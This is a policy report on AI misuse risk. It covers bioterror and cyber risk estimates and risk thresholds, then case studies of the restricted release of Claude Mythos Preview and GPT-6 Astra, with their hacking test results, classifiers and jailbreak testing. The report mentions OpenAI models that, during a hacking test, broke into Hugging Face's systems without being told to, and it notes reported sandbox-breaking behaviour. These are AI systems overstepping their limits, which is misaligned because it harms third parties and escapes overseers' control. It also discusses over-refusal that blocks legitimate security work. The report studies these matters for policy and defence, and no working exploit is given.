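The fourth input, willingness to attack, matters most. Righetti attributes the wide ranges mainly to uncertainty about this input for trained biologists and to the small chance of an enormous epidemic. Data exist on past epidemics, but he had to estimate willingness from loosely similar acts. Publicly known attempts by Americans to assassinate their president occur at a rate of roughly 0.1 per million people a year. A calculation from the number of people with extreme beliefs gave a far lower rate, while some survey respondents suggested up to 100 per million for trained biologists. Public records are also incomplete. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some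 experts told him that more than ten people a year intend one.

AI might raise willingness as well as skill. In Righetti's model, raising only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to one per million, keeps expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushes them above 100,000. A company that tests what its model can do learns about the change in skill but not the change in willingness.

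Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's draft first, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them, so their apparent agreement with him is limited support for his estimate. For several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline is better support, because Righetti didn't know it when he made his estimate. It is twice as high as his, perhaps partly because it includes laboratory accidents.

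### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so forecasters have more past cases to draw on. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti studied data-damaging worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. They asked security experts and forecasters to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Under that assumption, the median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damages rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The survey took place in 2025, before Claude Mythos, so the respondents were judging an ability they had not yet seen.

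Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of them, but human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human checked for implausible answers. Where both gave estimates, the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could find the particular step on which they disagree.

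Some of the feared events are also far beyond anything on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 report by van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

### Two kinds of threshold

A capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1, describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the yearly chance of a loss of a given size from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

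*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Companies should base most of their decisions on capability thresholds, because capabilities are much easier to test than risk is to estimate. But if a company sets these thresholds without estimating risk, it may unintentionally be far stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to disaster, and gave little attention to how likely that was. Under their procedure, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, maps the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company must have safeguards ready before a model reaches it.

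Righetti's figures show how a risk threshold might work. Suppose a government would accept an extra 0.5 percentage points of epidemic risk a year. In his scenario, AI enables ten more graduates in every hundred to make a virus, which adds about 0.85 points, so safeguards would have to begin well before AI had that effect. His reviewers' median estimates add 0.5 points, which would put the threshold almost exactly at ten in every hundred. Because such estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a company that has to meet a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

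### How much weight the estimates can bear

Expected deaths from engineered epidemics come almost entirely from events that have never happened. According to Righetti, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, yet his baseline is 2,000 deaths a year. The average death toll per epidemic also depends mostly on a few extreme cases. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but the range falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. A policy based on the average therefore depends heavily on the most extreme epidemics, which people know least about.

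It takes a very long time to test such estimates against experience. If the true yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, there is a 94 per cent chance of twenty years without an epidemic of this kind. If it is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 74 per cent, so twenty years without one would be only weak evidence about which estimate was right. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament nearly agreed about catastrophes from natural pathogens, at 0.85 and 1 per cent. The superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts for other biological catastrophes, for which there is less historical evidence.

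Forecasters have a short record on AI and biology, and they have both underestimated and overestimated the models. They expected models to take years longer to match virologists on a test, and they expected the models of 2025 to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. Virologists made the worst predictions of the trial that measured this help, with medians of 30 per cent success without AI and 40 per cent with it. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent, which was closer to the results of about 7 and 5 per cent. The 15 people who predicted the trial best also gave a lower epidemic risk, 0.18 per cent, and cut it to 0.10 per cent afterwards. This is only a weak reason to favour the lower estimates, because predicting students' laboratory work is a different skill from predicting terrorism.

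These calculations also leave out most of what society gives up through stricter oversight. The biological surveys cover deaths from human-caused epidemics and don't subtract deaths the same models might prevent through new drugs or vaccines. By the Forecasting Research Institute's medians, the full package of safeguards would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year. If it also delayed treatments that would have saved 2,000 people a year, it would do more harm than good. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to weigh benefits when choosing a risk threshold, but know of no easy way to do it. Shipping regulators have measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

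Defenders of these estimates reply that governments already regulate nuclear power and aviation on the basis of rare events. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and they don't wait for accidents to confirm the calculation. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain applies the same 1-in-10,000 limit to accidents that kill 1,000 people. The increase in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is 120 times that limit, for an epidemic at least 100 times as deadly. A tenth of that increase would still be 12 times the limit. Only the most sceptical quarter of forecasters in the later survey put the entire risk below the limit, at 0.005 per cent or less.

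The comparison works well for the principle but less well for the method. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times to learn how often it fails, and aviation has long accident records. Neither industry's main estimates depend on how many people want to cause a disaster. Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism do, and Righetti notes that two researchers, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and came to vastly different conclusions.

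A poor estimate can still justify a measure if the measure would be worthwhile even if the estimate were much too high. Righetti values each death averted at $8.75 million, following American government practice. At that rate, preventing even the increase of 120 deaths in the pessimistic version of the worked example is worth about $1 billion a year. That could justify a good deal of spending on filtering and DNA screening if they stop few legitimate users, but it would not clearly justify keeping a model with large medical benefits off the market. Righetti also favours targeted safeguards, and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

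## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld over its hacking ability

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so estimates of that risk depend on indirect tests and opinion. Hacking is easier to test because researchers can copy a program onto an isolated computer, direct a model to break into it and see whether it succeeds. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published results from such tests of Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model's hacking ability had come with its general skill at coding.

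Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

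### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it. To attack through it, someone has to write an exploit, which can be much harder than finding the flaw. Many flaws only crash a program, and modern systems have several layers of protection. Zero-day vulnerabilities are especially valuable to attackers because the software's makers do not know about them and so have no fix.

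To search for zero-days, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code in a closed environment and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies, each starting from a different file, and had another copy check the reports. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

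The bigger change from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model at the time, was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts. In another test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the team graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

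Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could use this skill too. They asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The skill therefore adds to expected harm by letting more people attempt attacks, as well as by extending what experts can do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks than about its ability to find difficult ones.

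Anthropic reported these results about its own model, and outsiders could check few of them in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that people can later confirm it had them at the time. The model could not turn every flaw it found into a working attack, including one in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart.

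### Why defenders got the model first

A report of a software flaw lets a maintainer fix it or a criminal exploit it, so a newly found flaw helps whoever acts on it first. A model that finds flaws quickly will help both sides, and it matters which side gets the model first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon, whatever it did with its own.

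Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run because of what happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input and check for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues think the short-term outcome depends on how carefully AI companies release such models. However, leading fuzzers such as AFL were free for anyone to download, so this precedent supports long-run optimism more than it supports holding a tool back.

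Anthropic could instead have released the model with filters against misuse. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. Filtering is especially difficult in cybersecurity, where a program's maintainer and a thief may make the same request. Restricting access to known organisations avoids guessing a stranger's intentions, but it leaves out every small company, hospital and volunteer not on the list. They benefit only when a partner repairs software they also use.

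### Repairs lag behind discoveries

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

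Large companies have paid staff to repair their own code, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Anthropic has scanned over a thousand of these projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the totals on the company's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

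| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while the number of reports grew by about 150 a week. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even with no new reports. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, because the count misses some unannounced fixes and many of the flaws are minor. The figures for the two dates are also not perfectly comparable, because the November totals include findings from all Claude models, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had just removed many duplicates.

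Human work limits the pace at every stage. By November the models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and found that 94 per cent were real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A published patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched.

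The number of serious flaws is also less certain than the number of real ones. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89 per cent of 198 findings. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and they upheld that rating for only 62 per cent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public record after almost five months. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also could not reconcile the 421 patches on the dashboard with the 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these figures.

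*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, is more hostile. Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move", objects that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding them. Anthropic's own figures support him on patches. Outsiders had to run their own tests to compare Mythos with other models.

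### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview short exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts.

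AISI also built two larger simulations that require a long chain of actions. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that a model must take over in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview at first failed the other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that equipment.

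Later, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model that was generally available. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results:

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
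| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 therefore did as well as the first version of the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. The newer version finished "The Last Ones" twice as often, but with ten attempts each, the gap could easily be chance. Its three successes on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence of a lead. Both models solved nearly all of the longest of AISI's short tasks, so those tests could hardly distinguish between them.

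*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploits, to compare models more clearly. The group estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was seven months ahead of the trend in AI models' cyber ability, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The group thinks some people called the two models equal because they looked at results from the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

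AISI, which had no product to promote, confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself. But its simulated networks had no defenders and few security tools, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks, and would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

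The GPT-5.5 result shows that one company can achieve little by holding back a model if a competitor then releases something similar. The lack of a catastrophe in the few weeks after GPT-5.5's release is weak support for the sceptics who cited it to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Attackers need time to adopt new tools, victims may not notice an intrusion for months, and Epoch AI's comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 was considerably worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

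### Cheap models and the same flaws

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that such work needs a restricted frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took the vulnerability Anthropic had featured most prominently, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a stranger take complete control of some machines over a network. He extracted the function that contained the flaw and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, with an explanation of what the function does and where its input comes from. Each model got a single question and no tools.

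All eight models found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model worked out the whole problem and suggested a fix close to the maintainers' own, while another, which had done well on FreeBSD, rated the code as robust. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier", in which no model is best at every security task and larger models are not always better.

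Then a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort ran the repaired function through six of the models, three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers wrongly said it was unsafe. Only one model was right every time. Three models reported a vulnerability in every run, with or without the flaw, so a maintainer could not have told from their verdicts alone whether the code was safe. But their descriptions of the original flaw were broadly accurate, so they were not simply guessing.

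AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument. It operates its own system for finding and repairing flaws, built on models from several companies, and Fort, its founder and chief scientist, concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. He published the full transcripts and stated the test's main limits: the models received the right code, often with hints, and did not have to search for anything or run an attack.

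*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the first of these limits its main objection. It stresses that the AISLE test did not show that someone could make the same discoveries by pointing a cheap model at a large body of code. A program may contain thousands of functions, and knowing which one to examine is a large part of the work.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's conditions. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading closed models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and two were from the open-weight developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model had eight tries at each flaw, and none found either one completely and correctly. The models did much better when given only the relevant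 function. For the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right problem in all eight tries, and the Qwen model did so in seven.

Semgrep marked strictly, so "none" is a little harsh. In two of its eight tries with the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right function first and explained part of the flaw. Eight tries are also very few compared with the roughly one thousand runs Anthropic used on OpenBSD. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all eight tries about 43 per cent of the time. The results also depend on the setup. Semgrep's Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight tries with the whole file, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the same model found it in three out of three tries when another company, Vidoc, ran the test.

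AISLE then tried to answer the objection about pre-selected code. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that goes through every file, has a cheap model look for flaws, and makes the model recheck its findings over several rounds. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired version, they wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18, so the extra checks had removed most of the false alarms.

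Fort also ran the program on the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, using the smallest model that OpenAI sold at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. His team examined the best 30 to 40 with help from stronger coding assistants, and some were real, unfixed bugs, including one about 26 years old. The weekend's work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model fees. But Fort had written the instructions with common flaws of this type in mind, and the seriousness of the oldest bug was still undecided. He also expected the program to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

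### Finding flaws and building attacks

Cheap models can find many serious vulnerabilities if someone builds a good search around them, so the claim that only frontier models pose this danger is too strong when it comes to finding flaws. Semgrep's later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, tested for one kind of website flaw, which lets a user reach records that belong to someone else. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it on both that measure and accuracy for $4.29 a run. The test was not quite fair, since Semgrep graded Mythos differently and ran it in a tool that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

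The rise in reported vulnerabilities doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 major organisations and found 142 per cent more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. A better model could explain this, but so could Glasswing's $100 million, which paid for far more searching than before. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world, had already used several other AI scanners. Only one of the five problems Mythos Preview reported in curl was a real vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

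Fort accepts that models like Mythos may stand apart in building attacks, though he thinks the gap would narrow if smaller models had proper tools. AISLE asked its models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody tested them. The best evidence for the gap is the Firefox comparison (181 successes to two), AISI's simulations and Epoch AI's index. As of spring 2026, only the leading models could reliably turn a flaw into a working attack or take over a network without expert help. But those models included GPT-5.5, and open-weight models tend to follow within months.

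How much a frontier model helps an attacker therefore depends on the attacker's skill. A skilled attacker can find flaws with a cheap model and write the exploit unaided, so Mythos would mostly save time. Someone who cannot write exploits gains much more, because the model does the step that used to stop them. Rules aimed at frontier models could limit the help such people get, but would do little to hinder skilled attackers.

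Defenders outside Glasswing could do a great deal without Mythos. Anthropic reports that companies used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks, and Fort argues that defenders should not wait for access to Mythos. Part of what they missed was accuracy. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so the same skill that makes the model dangerous also saves a lot of work for reviewers who are short of time.

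### From Mythos to Fable

The complete block on public access lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, replaced Mythos Preview for approved users and was modestly better at hacking. By then, Glasswing had grown to about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

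Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable's answers. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

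Other testers did make such attempts. An open competition with rewards produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks altogether is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they do large-scale harm. For this purpose it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak prompted US export controls within weeks, and that both models returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

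The company has kept the two versions since then. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into its Specialized Access level. Access to the hacking skill therefore no longer depends on an invitation to a single project. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

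*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released on the same day, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as before. If so, many of the requests that the earlier version blocked were harmless, as seems to have been true of Fable 5's biology filter. But the drop could also mean that more harmful requests get through. To tell which, testers would need to count both the dangerous requests that each version answered and the harmless ones that it refused.

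## GPT-6 Astra, released with its hacking ability restricted

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced much the same decision over GPT-6 Astra that Anthropic had faced over Claude Mythos Preview. It released Astra to the public 27 days after first warning about the model's hacking ability, but reserved the most advanced functions for vetted users. OpenAI followed a written policy that sorts its models into tiers, so the case shows how a separate tier works when a single company sets and applies its own rules.

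### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its policy in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must then also have the safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model, because an insider could misuse the model or it could do damage by itself during a test.

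In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

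A hardened system has extra protection against attack. Neither condition specifies how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened", so people at OpenAI have to use judgment as well as test scores to decide the rating.

OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a model rated Critical, and in the 2025 text it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

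### From warning to release

OpenAI was already tightening its security when Astra's results came in. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. Nobody had told the models to do this, so it was not misuse, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

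On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on the model except work that already met new security rules. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

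This was narrower than the halt that the 2025 text describes. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had not yet rated the model Critical and was specifying the missing safeguards as it went, but OpenAI also got to decide how to interpret the text. Even so, Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking concerns.

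OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model on 3 September. It had never announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the safety work delayed the release.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. The most quoted result is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI doubts this score because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one that it recalled.

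OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control in up to 31.5 per cent of attempts. This result is not directly comparable with its ExploitBench score, which counts the best of five attempts and gives partial credit, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how Astra handles an unfamiliar flaw. Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test.

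Astra performed clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports Astra's ExploitGym score, and the security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber independently.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Write exploits for known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out what a program does without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
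| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to OpenAI's own defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The strongest evidence comes from two longer trials on widely used products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

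Irregular's results are a little less alarming. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are also not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI could probably have defended a rating of High on this evidence. Its choice of a stricter rating is sensible if tests tend to understate what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

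### How well Astra refuses

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check conversations and block dangerous answers. The company can also restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep making such requests. For accounts that look risky, it switches Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most dual-use security work.

To test the training alone, OpenAI turned the other layers off and gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0 per cent (53.9 to 64.1).

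The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those. The improvement is mostly in resisting deliberate tricks, since in more ordinary chats about security Astra scored slightly worse for safety than GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.970 out of 1 against 0.983.

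A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent still lets through about one prompt in twelve. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers would stop some of them, but OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone because people can keep trying.

With all the layers of safeguards on, OpenAI's automated search still found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The search had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard rules, which an outside attacker doesn't have. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

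### What the restriction costs

At launch, ordinary users could ask Astra to review code for security problems but not to create exploits. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work that agencies and businesses do to fix their security weaknesses. Defenders who cannot test an exploit have more trouble telling an urgent flaw from a harmless one.

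The safeguards also affect people who have nothing to do with security. OpenAI added a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and the company warns that this may interrupt harmless work, especially long tasks. If it does, someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a company runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's main way of reducing these costs for defenders. It gives vetted users a version of the model that refuses less security work. OpenAI measured how often each version completed two kinds of task that defenders need but attackers could also use:

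| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| | Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| | Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Both models reached 100 per cent with Daybreak Blue for finding, analysing and patching flaws. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol already refused nearly all exploit writing, so ordinary users lost little that they had before, though they do not benefit from Astra's greater skill.

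Daybreak Blue's usefulness depends on who can join. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to expand. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by verifying their identity, so a volunteer maintainer has a way in that an invitation-only project would not offer. Individual members must turn on extra account security, because anyone who stole a trusted account would get the same access. Members still face restrictions. In a broader test of advanced hacking tasks, many of them outside the programme's defensive purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests.

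### After the release

OpenAI's updates to the system card through 29 September corrected some figures and added results for new products. They did not report how many real attacks the safeguards had stopped or missed, so the evidence on misuse still comes almost entirely from tests before the release.

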